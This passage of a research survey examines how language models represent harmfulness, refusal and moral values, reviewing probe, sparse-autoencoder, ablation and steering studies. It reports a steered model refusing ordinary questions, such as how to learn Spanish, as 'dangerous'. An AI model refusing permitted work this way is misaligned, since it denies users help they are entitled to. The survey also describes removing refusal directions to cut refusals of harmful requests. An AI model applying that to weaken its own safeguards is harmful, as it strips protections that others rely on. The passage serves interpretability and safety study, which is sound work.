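Training on many datasets doesn't remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out one at a time for testing. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on new prompts from familiar collections, gave AUROCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than this did. Between 28% and 44% of the most important SAE latents were shortcuts that depended on the dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did the same with 29 datasets and found that performance depended much more on which dataset was left out than on the type of probe. It concludes that the probes learn a mixture of intent and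 surface features of the data. A new dataset can differ in format, source and type of attack as well as in the harm requested, so a probe's success or failure on it can't be attributed to the kind of harm alone.

### A nearly one-dimensional harm subspace

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe vectors. This looks like direct evidence against the model having a separate direction for each kind of harm.

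This evidence is much weaker because all 55 probes used the same ten Alpaca prompts as their harmless class. Anything that distinguished those prompts from the harmful questions would appear in every probe. Suppose the 55 kinds are perpendicular, as in the earlier example, and each probe vector is one kind's unit direction minus a common vector that represents the ten prompts. If the common vector is about 4.3 times as long as each unit direction, it accounts for 95% of the total. Length, topic or style could easily create such a difference.

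The probes' results on other data are inconclusive. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes into one detector and tested it on HarmBench and a set of school maths problems. Average accuracy was 0.65, or 0.60 for probes on the residual stream. When they removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, accuracy remained high, so the information wasn't confined to the first direction. A more informative test would train on 54 kinds of harm and test on the remaining one, using varied and closely matched harmless prompts.

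*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used this sort of design with a different method, removing weights from the model. It selected the weights using examples from one category of harm, excluding any that also belonged to a second category, and then tested the effect of removing them on the second category. It reports a mechanism shared across harm types, but that mechanism produces harmful answers and may not be the one that recognises harmful requests.

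There is also evidence that a model can have both a general harm direction and category-specific ones. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separated a general harm direction from the directions for 11 categories, leaving a remainder for each. Some remainders still made the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while others mostly represented the category's subject matter. If this result holds, even a real shared direction may not contain everything that the model treats as harmful.

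None of these probing studies cleanly excludes one kind of harm from training and then tests the probe on it. Their results are compatible with a component shared across kinds of harm, and the better-controlled studies make it unlikely that probes detect only vocabulary. The results don't establish how much the model's representations of dissimilar harms, such as tax fraud and poisoning, have in common.

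### Are the latents faithful to unfamiliar concepts?

Some researchers think comparisons like the one in the DeepMind study are unfair to SAEs. A probe is trained to reproduce human labels, while an SAE is trained to find structure in the activations without any labels. Suppose the model has a concept that correlates at 0.98 with human judgements of harmful intent. A latent that matched that concept perfectly would score lower than a probe on the human labels, even though it described the model better. A commenter on the study by Smith and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers should care about the model's version of the concept.

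Kantamneni and colleagues found an example that supports this argument in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text did better than a probe using 128 latents, which did considerably better than the dense probe. The dense probe had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes. The latent, which the SAE had learned without labels, was less affected by them.

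The opposing view is that SAEs distort whatever concepts the model has. When a property of a text is broad and continuous, an SAE may divide its training data into ever smaller clusters, which can be features of the data more than of the model. The "living room" latent may be an example. It could faithfully represent a separate English concept, or it could be a fragment of a concept that covers several languages.

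The loss from reconstruction is harder to explain by a difference in concepts alone, because a probe on the reconstruction can combine all the latents in any proportions and doesn't depend on any single latent matching a human category. If the probe still performs worse out of distribution, the SAE has lost information that was in the activations. The ablation at "short" also showed that a latent can miss a case where the model uses the direction. So at least some latents describe the model inaccurately, regardless of whether the human labels are good.

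Even so, an SAE could accurately capture a particular boundary in the model. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The most informative prompts would be those on which a harm latent and the human label disagree. If the latent predicted behaviour on those prompts better than the label did, its apparent gap would partly reflect how the model represents harm. But refusal can combine several judgements, so the test would work better with several behaviours, such as explaining a risk or warning a third party.

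A latent that faithfully represents an unfamiliar concept may still be less useful than a probe for finding harmful requests. Smith and colleagues count this against SAEs as a practical tool. But an SAE with this weakness could still describe the model accurately, and only the accuracy of that description is relevant to where a gap comes from.

### Measuring absorption of harm

No published measurement of absorption, including those in *SAEBench* and by Dalili and Mahdavi, appears to use harm or moral labels. The DeepMind study shows that single latents detect harmful intent poorly, but it doesn't measure how often a more specific latent supplies a missing harm direction.

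Simply replacing the letter probe with a harm probe would give misleading results. In the model with 16 separate kinds of harm, the probe's direction is the sum of all of them, so a latent that perfectly represents poisoning has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with it. On a poisoning request, that latent would account for the entire harm reading, while the latents for other kinds of harm would be inactive. Dalili and Mahdavi's criterion for full absorption requires a similarity of only 0.025 and a contribution of at least 40%. Unless the poisoning latent counted as one of the main harm latents, the request would be classified as absorption, even though the model has no general concept of harm to absorb.

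A better test would compute the harm direction from harmful requests other than poisoning, then measure how much the poisoning latent contributes to that direction. In the model without a shared harm concept, the contribution would be zero. If it were well above zero, and the harm latent did not activate on poisoning requests that contained the direction, that would be good evidence that the SAE had moved part of a shared harm representation into the poisoning latent.

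## Interventions on harmfulness and refusal directions

Ablation and steering directly test whether the model uses the direction a harm probe finds. Probing alone wouldn't show this, even if the probe transferred to every unseen kind of harm.

A direction that lets a probe detect harm may have little effect on the model's answers. When Shah and colleagues removed the single direction that dominated the 55 harm probes for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts went from 89% to 91%. Removing all 55 directions also gave 91%. If Llama relied on the dominant direction to recognise harmful requests, removing it should have made the answers less safe. The direction may be unused, but it may also be redundant, because new probes still detected harm after the removal and later layers may have had another route to the same information.

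### From one refusal direction to refusal cones

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. They found it by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results seemed to show that refusal has one mechanism.

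In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can do this, and described refusal cones with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero,

where the b's are its edges. A two-dimensional cone is a wedge, and any direction between its two edges controls refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. The layers in between are not linear, so removing one direction can change how far later activations extend along another.

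Pan et al. (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, likewise found a dominant refusal direction and secondary directions that strengthen or weaken it. Some of the secondary directions relate to role-playing and hypothetical stories. By the end of 2025, the single refusal direction appeared to be one of several related directions.

### Eleven categories of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a text-only model is asked to transcribe a recording or when a question leaves out what it is about. Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories. Six cover safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things the model can't do or be, two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one covers harmless requests that look dangerous.

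In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. If each direction consisted of a common part and its own perpendicular part, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that each direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the common part.

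The directions form clear groups that the average doesn't show. The directions for four kinds of harmful or inappropriate request from one benchmark had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with each other. A direction for general harmful requests had similarities of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four categories about capability or missing information. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that pool appears in all ten and may somewhat inflate the high figures. The shared pool can't explain the low figures, because they come from directions that also used it.

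Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect, which Joad and colleagues compare to a single control knob. The test set had 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. At full strength, each direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts in each group.

The similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At a lower strength, the directions for the four non-safety categories made Gemma refuse 47% to 71% of the harmless prompts, while the other directions already made it refuse at least 96%. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at the strength reported.

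A simple model accounts for both the agreement and the differences. Suppose later layers trigger refusal based on the activation's component along one direction u. Adding αr to the activation raises that component by α(r·u), so a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to u needs about 3.3 times the strength of u to have the same effect. Any direction with a positive component along u will cause refusals if researchers add enough of it. The steering result therefore shows that the 11 directions have something in common, but not that the same thing normally causes all 11 kinds of refusal.

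The directions also affected the reasons given for refusing. In Gemma, with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every sampled refusal referred to the model's nature or abilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of sampled refusals described the request as unclear. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

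Removal separated the categories better than steering did. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, Gemma refused at most 15% of the test prompts in any of the six safety categories, but 34% to 45% in the four non-safety ones. They report that roughly 30% to 50% of non-safety prompts were still refused across the three models, although the rate was lower for incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen. Non-safety refusals therefore depend on something besides the safety direction. But Gemma had refused all of the test prompts before the removal, so more than half of its non-safety refusals depended on the safety direction too.

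Removing the direction of any single category from Gemma changed at most 14% of its refusals on a mixed set of prompts, and usually less than 4%. Removing the hate speech direction changed about one refusal in 227. If Gemma's refusals of hate speech had depended on that direction alone, that number should have been much larger. Yet a direction computed from all the categories together had a broad effect. This suggests that refusal draws on several overlapping signals, and that averaging over many categories picks out what they share. But another safety direction, from one of the same benchmarks, also had a large effect, so the outcome depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

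### What a shared core of latents implies about absorption

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for what the categories have in common. For each category, they ranked latents by how much more often each one fired on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones. Steering with the average decoder vector of the top ten latents reproduced the effect of the dense directions. The top 1,000 latents in each category included a large core shared by all 11 categories and a tail of more specific latents, such as those for harassment, stock tips or transcribing audio.

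The core is probably smaller than reported. Joad and colleagues count 893 latents that appear in all 11 lists at Gemma's layer 20, but by their pairwise counts, two of those lists share only 767 latents, so the core can't be larger than that. Some of the shared latents may also be unrelated to refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports an average of about 91 active latents per token for an SAE of the same size at this layer. If fewer than 1,000 latents fired more often on refused prompts, latents with a score of zero would fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could appear in all 11.

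A core of general latents that fire in every category would be evidence against complete absorption, because no such latents would remain if the specific latents had fully absorbed the refusal direction. An SAE should produce this core and a tail of specific latents when the activations contain both a shared direction and specific ones, and the general latents have not been fully absorbed.

The ranking doesn't rule out partial absorption, though, because it uses average firing rates. A latent that fired on 60% of refused prompts and 10% of answered ones would rank high even though it missed 40% of refusals. Some core latents also may not represent anything general, since a latent can belong to every category by responding to several unrelated things. One was labeled "commissioned public-harm communications" when the annotation used prompts from all categories, and "unsupported modality request"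 when it used only requests that exceed the model's abilities.

Testing for this would take a measurement like the one for first letters, made on refused prompts where a core latent is inactive. Joad and colleagues come close by rebuilding each category's direction from its top-ranked latents. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 to 0.97, so the latents together represent the direction. Splitting that reconstruction into the contributions of the core and the tail would show how much the specific latents have taken over from the core.

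Even a complete answer would cover refusal, not harmfulness, because the activations came from the token just before the reply. A general "harmful request" latent could fail to fire on many harmful requests at the user's words, even if a general "refuse" latent fired whenever it should a few tokens later.

### Two components of refusal in Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova asked whether Gemma 2 9B handles refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. Comparing each set of prompts with ordinary questions gave two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.25. The harmful-content direction had a similarity of 0.68 with a refusal direction computed with Arditi and colleagues' method, while the self-reference direction had a similarity of 0.24.

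They then removed the SAE latents most associated with each kind of refusal. Removing the harmful-content latents lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Removing the self-reference latents lowered refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. However, many of the self-reference refusals became evasive answers rather than disclosures, which means much of the change was in wording.

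The study was mainly about how the model words its refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction to questions about the model itself, Gemma still refused, but now talked about harm and illegality. Words about these topics rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 for random directions. In a related test, setting the harmful-content latents to their usual level for harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish because this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". So these latents affect the reasons Gemma gives for refusing and also make it more likely to refuse.

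This pattern could come from two separate refusal circuits in Gemma, or from two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate circuits because the two kinds of latents had different effects at different depths. The self-reference latents had a modest effect from an early layer onwards, while the harmful-content latents had none until the middle of the network. But detectors can form at different depths even if they feed the same mechanism. Removing the harmful-content latents at the latest layer tested also weakened refusals about the model itself, as we would expect if both kinds of refusal shared a late mechanism. With only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, the data are too limited to show which explanation is right.

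### Harmfulness as a judgement and refusal as an action

A single direction can make a model refuse both a request to transcribe a recording and a request for hate speech, even though the two requests involve no common value. Evidence for a unified concept of harm therefore has to come from directions that represent the judgement that a request is harmful, rather than the act of refusing it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction separate from refusal by reading activations at two places: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Activations at the first position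 thus reflect harmfulness, while those at the second reflect whether the model is about to accept or refuse.

Steering along either direction can cause refusals, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and permitted only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, adding it should have pushed the answer towards "No".

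Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but the evidence for this half of the result is weaker, because the direction might favour the word "No" whatever the judgement. When they added it to a request about making a bomb, the answer went from "Certainly" to "No". It is more plausible that the direction promotes words of refusal than that the model now considers the bomb harmless, as the answer literally means. If so, the unchanged "No" on the cake is little evidence either way about the model's judgement.

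The effect of the harmfulness direction varies across models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test and reversed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, an initial effect disappeared in a rerun that matched the size of the steering and used random directions for comparison.

The model's judgement of harm also looks less unified than its refusal. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the same work, reports that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* (Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, 2026) examines seven kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. The directions shared a general component but never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs,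 and financial and other non-violent crime stayed close together, while the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart. Some of this structure existed before training began, so it must come partly from the wording of the prompts.

Maruyama and colleagues also steered the finished model. Adding harm directions from late in training made it refuse more often, sometimes on nearly all prompts, but subtracting them reduced refusals only modestly. Harmfulness seems to be one of several inputs to refusal.

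### How the two directions relate across layers

How separate the harmfulness and refusal directions are depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B they are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers, and that five families of models share this structure. An intervention in the middle layers would therefore change both directions at once, and researchers couldn't tell from its effect on behaviour which one mattered.

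*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a different pattern in a multilingual model, where the harm direction was nearly perpendicular at every layer to the change in activations that accompanies refusal (cosine at most 0.10). The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since the other study compares two directions computed from prompts. In both, harm and refusal are separate in the late layers, where the model prepares its reply.

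Changes during training support the same conclusion. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They examined each layer's two components separately: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token by itself. Probes could already detect harmfulness before this training and didn't systematically improve afterwards. But in all 18 models, the MLPs favoured refusal words more strongly after training when the prompt was harmful. The median share of this effect that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

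The two stages are connected. When Weng and colleagues altered the output of early attention layers, the model's tendency to refuse shifted, and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values reversed much of the shift. This order fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction in Olmo 3 has a cosine of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the model before assistant training. If these results are right, refusal training mostly attached a new action to distinctions the model could already make. They don't settle whether those distinctions include a general one.

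### A concept stored or assembled

A model could treat all harmful requests alike in two ways. It could store harm as a single direction h, so that every harmful request has a component along h, which later layers read. Or it could store only specific directions for poisoning, fraud and so on, and later layers could read the sum of the components along them.

Suppose that a later layer in the imaginary model with 16 perpendicular kinds of harm reads activations along w, the normalised sum of the 16 directions. If researchers remove w, the reading falls from 0.25 to 0 for all 16 kinds, and the model stops treating any of them as harmful. The use test then appears to find a unified concept, although the model never stored a general feature. A poisoning request still has 0.94 of its original component along the poisoning direction after w is removed.

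Steering doesn't separate the cases any better. Adding w to the activation for a harmless request raises the later layer's reading, just as adding h would in the other model. The resulting activation represents a little of every kind of harm, which no real request would produce, but the later layer responds only to the total.

We could say that the second model uses the concept as a unit but doesn't store it as one, because the weights of the later layer unify it. That layer may then write its result along a single new direction, such as one for refusing, so a concept can be assembled at one layer and stored from the next layer on.

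Much of the evidence on refusal fits assembly, in which the model combines many judgements into one action. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary by category while refusal directions are more consistent, as assembly would predict. Khindkar and Povarova found that removing a latent mainly affected its own kind of refusal, except late in the network. Weng and colleagues found that the model writes the refusal signal late, which is consistent with combining judgements shortly before it replies. All of these results are also compatible with a stored harm direction that is one of several inputs to refusal.

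The evidence for storage is what different harms share before that point. The general component in Olmo is one example, although it may partly reflect the prompts' wording. The similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 between harm-related refusal directions in Gemma are higher, but Joad and colleagues measured them just before the reply, where the model may already have combined its judgements. The effect of the harmfulness direction on the question about cake is consistent with both accounts, since adding a sum of specific directions could have the same effect.

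### An experiment to separate storage from assembly

Researchers could turn the held-out test for probes into an intervention by computing a direction from 15 of the 16 kinds, removing it, and measuring the effect on the sixteenth, which should be unlike the rest. For the sixteenth kind, the removal would take away nearly all of what the later layer reads if the model stores a shared direction as strong as each specific one, and would change nothing if the model stores only the specific directions.

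| | Reading before removal | After removal, kinds used to compute the direction | After removal, kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm stored as one direction** | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| **Harm assembled from specific directions** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

None of the interventions above follows this design. Removing Joad and colleagues' safety direction affected safety refusals on other benchmarks, but those benchmarks cover many of the same harms. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* kept categories separate, but it examined how models write harmful answers, not how they judge requests.

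The intervention would have to come at the end of the user's instruction, before every kind of harm has led to the same action. The experiment would measure the model's judgement, for instance through its answers to questions about whether a request could hurt someone, worded so that half the time "yes" means harmful and half the time "no" does.

Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment shows how to find out what a decision depends on without removing anything. It uses pairs of closely matched requests that lead to opposite judgements. The method swaps activations between the two members of a pair, first entirely and then only within a chosen set of k directions, and computes

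R(k) = change caused by swapping k directions / change caused by swapping everything

for refusal and for moral judgement. With 16 directions computed from moral texts in Olmo 3, R was 0.66 for moral judgement but only 0.24 for refusal. A single harm direction gave 0.33 for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harm and not on moral content more broadly. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero, and Olmo 3 rarely refuses in the first place.

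The results differed in Llama 3.1 8B, where R was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, and the harm direction alone gave 0.59. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the models' refusal directions, accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed in Olmo 3 but fell from 75% to 60% in Llama, while removing random directions had almost no effect. So action and judgement may be separate in one model and entangled in another.

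The same swap could test whether the model stores the harmfulness of fraud along the same direction as other kinds of harm. Researchers would compute a harm direction without any fraud requests, then swap only the component along it between a fraudulent request and a matched honest one. If the model's judgement of harm changed with that component, the fraudulent request must have contained the same harm direction. The swap would also help when removing the component has no effect, as with the 55 probes, because it adds the component to a request that lacked it, so a redundant copy elsewhere in the original request can't hide the result.

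## The geometry of moral and value concepts

Refusal can look unified because many different judgements lead to the same action. Moral concepts such as cruelty, cheating and disloyalty have no single action in common, so researchers compare their directions. If the directions coincide, the model represents the concepts as one, and if they are perpendicular, it represents them as unrelated. The directions could also differ but share a component, as Gemma's refusal directions did.

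Most of this work uses Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from social psychology and sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. This division is contested. One rival theory has seven domains based on cooperation, and another reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm.

### Six foundations in base models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the six foundations in three OLMo base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe trained on 32 of these pairs gave each foundation's direction.

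The paper calls the possible patterns collapse, isolation and integration. In collapse, the mean cosine similarity between the six directions is near 1, so the model detects morality but doesn't distinguish between kinds of morality. In isolation, the mean is near 0. In integration, the mean is between these values and the similarities vary in some structured way.

In the smallest model, the mean similarity between directions was between 0.23 and 0.27 in the layers where the directions stayed fairly stable when the sentences were resampled. The 7-billion-parameter model gave slightly lower values. If each direction consists of a shared part and a perpendicular part of its own, a similarity of 0.26 means that the shared part makes up about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

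The six directions also spanned five dimensions at every layer. This is the maximum possible because the analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions from each one. The results sum to zero, so any five of them determine the sixth. The paper takes the five-dimensional span as ruling out collapse. It does rule out exact collapse, since subtracting the average from six identical directions would leave only zeros. But it doesn't distinguish isolation from integration, because six random directions would also span five dimensions.

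The low similarities rule out near-collapse, which the dimension count can't do by itself. If every pair of directions had a similarity of 0.99, subtracting the average would remove almost everything, but the tiny remainders would still spread evenly over five dimensions.

The mean similarity is well above zero, which is evidence for integration over isolation. But any probes that separate loaded text from neutral text might share a component, so Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean similarity was only 0.013.

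Another control shows that a shared component can easily be an artefact. Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one common set of 40 neutral statements, instead of giving each concept its own matched set. Their mean similarity rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. This strengthens the doubt about the 55 harm probes for Llama, which all used the same ten harmless prompts.

The figure of 0.013 is a weaker comparison than it looks, because tense, topic and sentiment have little to do with each other, whereas the foundations are all moral concepts. Six sports or six emotions might share as large a component as the six foundations do. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that moral sentences tend to be emotional and that the study doesn't control for this. The shared component could therefore represent morality, emotional intensity or perhaps just conflict between people.

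The model seems to learn most of this common part in training, whatever it represents. With random initial weights, the mean similarity was 0.06. It rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000. If the common part came only from the wording of the sentences, it should have been there from the start.

The arrangement of the directions doesn't clearly match the theory, which groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding groups together. The statistical test could not have confirmed this grouping, because six foundations split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10. In the last layer of the smallest model, the most similar pairs were loyalty with authority (0.42) and liberty with authority (0.39). Liberty and authority are nearly opposite values,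 but texts about either tend to involve orders, rules and resistance, so the angles between directions may partly reflect subject matter.

The foundation directions also capture only a small part of what makes a story morally charged. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a patient's pain. About 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two foundation directions, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Using all six foundation directions added little. The moral story still scored higher than its neutral partner along the foundation directions in more than 90% of pairs. A probe can therefore detect a concept reliably along a direction that represents little of the text's moral content.

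It is still unclear whether the models use these directions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about other foundations. But the experiment didn't include random directions for comparison, and Reblitz-Richardson calls it preliminary.

### Dense directions and latents for the same foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of SAE dictionary and model on moral content in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They computed dense directions for five moral foundations (all but liberty) and then looked for SAE latents that match them.

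The study covers the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, Yu and colleagues used about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as someone mocking a stranger on a train. Another set of scenes showed people breaking a social convention without doing anything immoral. A foundation's direction is the mean last-token activation for its scenes minus the mean for the convention-breaking scenes.

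They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, and for all five foundations, posts with the label lay further along the direction than non-moral posts did. But the separation was weak. Even at the layers where the posts separated best, the median AUROC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where guessing gives 0.5. The models may represent the foundations better than these results suggest, because short Reddit posts are noisy and the directions came from a very different kind of text.

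Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with each other and concluded that models separate morality into several dimensions, which supports pluralist theories over harm-based ones. The separation varied widely between pairs of foundations. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but posts about loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, which is consistent with their high similarity in OLMo.

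These comparisons can't rule out a general moral concept, because they remove it. Suppose every immoral scene has a component m for being wrong and a component u for its foundation. The direction that contrasts care with loyalty is then

(m + u_care) − (m + u_loyalty) = u_care − u_loyalty

and m has disappeared. Even the contrast with broken conventions removes whatever those scenes share with immoral ones, such as somebody doing what they shouldn't. A model that put all wrongs on a single scale of harm and also recorded what kind each one was would produce the same separation.

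The SAE part of the study used four of the models: both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and the base version of Qwen3 30B. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents each, or about 33,000 for Qwen3. At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues took the ten latents whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with each foundation's dense direction.

This method would find some agreement even with random vectors. Among 131,000 of them in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, the one closest to a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.07 with it. But the Llama latents matched the foundations clearly better than they matched arbitrary directions at every layer tested. The match peaked in the middle of the network, at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the chat version. In Qwen2.5, it was high in the early layers, dipped, and peaked at layer 23. In Qwen3, it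 stayed low until layer 39.

To find out what the latents respond to, the researchers collected the texts that activated each one most strongly from a sample of 50,000 web documents. GPT-5.1 described the pattern and named a foundation where one seemed to fit, and human experts checked its work. The paper lists 68 latents with a foundation:

| Foundation | Latents listed | Examples of what they respond to |
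|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 32 | Atrocities, bullying, compassion, early childhood, healthy food |
| **Authority** | 28 | Governments, job hierarchies, official guidelines, mentions of assistants |
| **Fairness** | 4 | Corporate duties, laws and court decisions, quality of medical studies |
| **Sanctity** | 4 | Religious education, pious women, immunity to disease |
| **Loyalty** | 0 | |

Many of these latents represent topics more than moral concepts. A latent for low-calorie food is somewhat related to care, but no one could use it to learn whether the model judged an act to be cruel. The assignments also need some caution, because the paper's text describes one latent as a care latent for emotional distress, while its table lists the same latent under authority, for management systems.

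None of the listed care latents covers care as a whole, which fits both the dictionary explanation and the model explanation. Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of loyalty latents to the small sample of web documents, not to the models. But loyalty also had the weakest dense direction. When a latent and a dense direction both do badly on a concept, the cause is more likely to be the activations or the labelled texts than the dictionary.

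### Steering with directions and with latents

Yu and colleagues next tested both kinds of direction by steering. They added each moral foundation's direction to the model's activations, at up to 20% of the activation's usual length, and measured how much that foundation's score changed on a standard questionnaire. With dense directions, the score rose and fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

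This evidence is weaker than it seems. For each combination, the researchers picked the layer with the steepest positive effect among those with a nearly linear response, and small changes to a network often have nearly linear effects. The main result also concerns only the matching score, so a direction that simply made the model choose higher numbers could produce the same result.

A second experiment avoids that problem. It steered models along the difference between care and authority and measured their answers to a questionnaire about general values, after correcting for any tendency to give high or low ratings. The steering was expected to increase concern for others and reduce attachment to tradition and conformity, and the effect had the expected sign in 64 of 84 cases. On a question about political ideology, the effect had the expected sign in only 4 of 14 models.

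For each foundation, Yu and colleagues added up the decoder vectors of the ten matching latents, scaled the sum to length one and steered along it. In 17 of 20 combinations, this had a larger effect on the questionnaire than steering along the dense direction. In the chat version of Llama, the dense directions for loyalty and authority had little effect, while the latents had a clear one. However, the latents also reduced that model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 points at the highest strength, compared with 0.6 for the dense directions.

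This doesn't show that the SAE represents the foundations without gaps, because a sum of ten vectors can match the dense direction much better than any one of them does. If the ten have equal length, are perpendicular to each other, and each have a cosine of 0.2 with the dense direction, their sum has a cosine of 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63.

Steering uses only the decoder vectors, so it doesn't test for gaps in when the encoder makes a latent fire. Under absorption, the decoders of specific latents contain part of the parent's direction. Choosing latents with similar decoders would therefore select the ones that had absorbed it. The ten care latents could steer the model well even if a general care latent failed to fire on half of all cruel acts.

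The absorption test described above for poisoning would also work on this data. The care scenes include both physical and emotional harm, so researchers could compute a direction from the scenes of physical harm alone and apply it to the scenes of emotional harm.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked whether models distinguish moral value from other kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. Another set described the same acts but also mentioned an object, such as a watch, at one of four price levels. Each set had 68 sentences.

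People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with actual prices.

Morality influenced the ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and cheap objects hardly changed the ratings of morality. Many open-weight models showed this effect, while the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost none of it in their ratings. It also appeared in base models, so assistant training can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that it starts with the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and objects alike.

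They computed a direction in the models' activations for each kind of value by taking the difference in means: good deeds minus bad ones, correct sentences minus incorrect ones, and expensive objects minus cheap ones. They then projected each test sentence's activations onto these directions. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the projections for morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.75.

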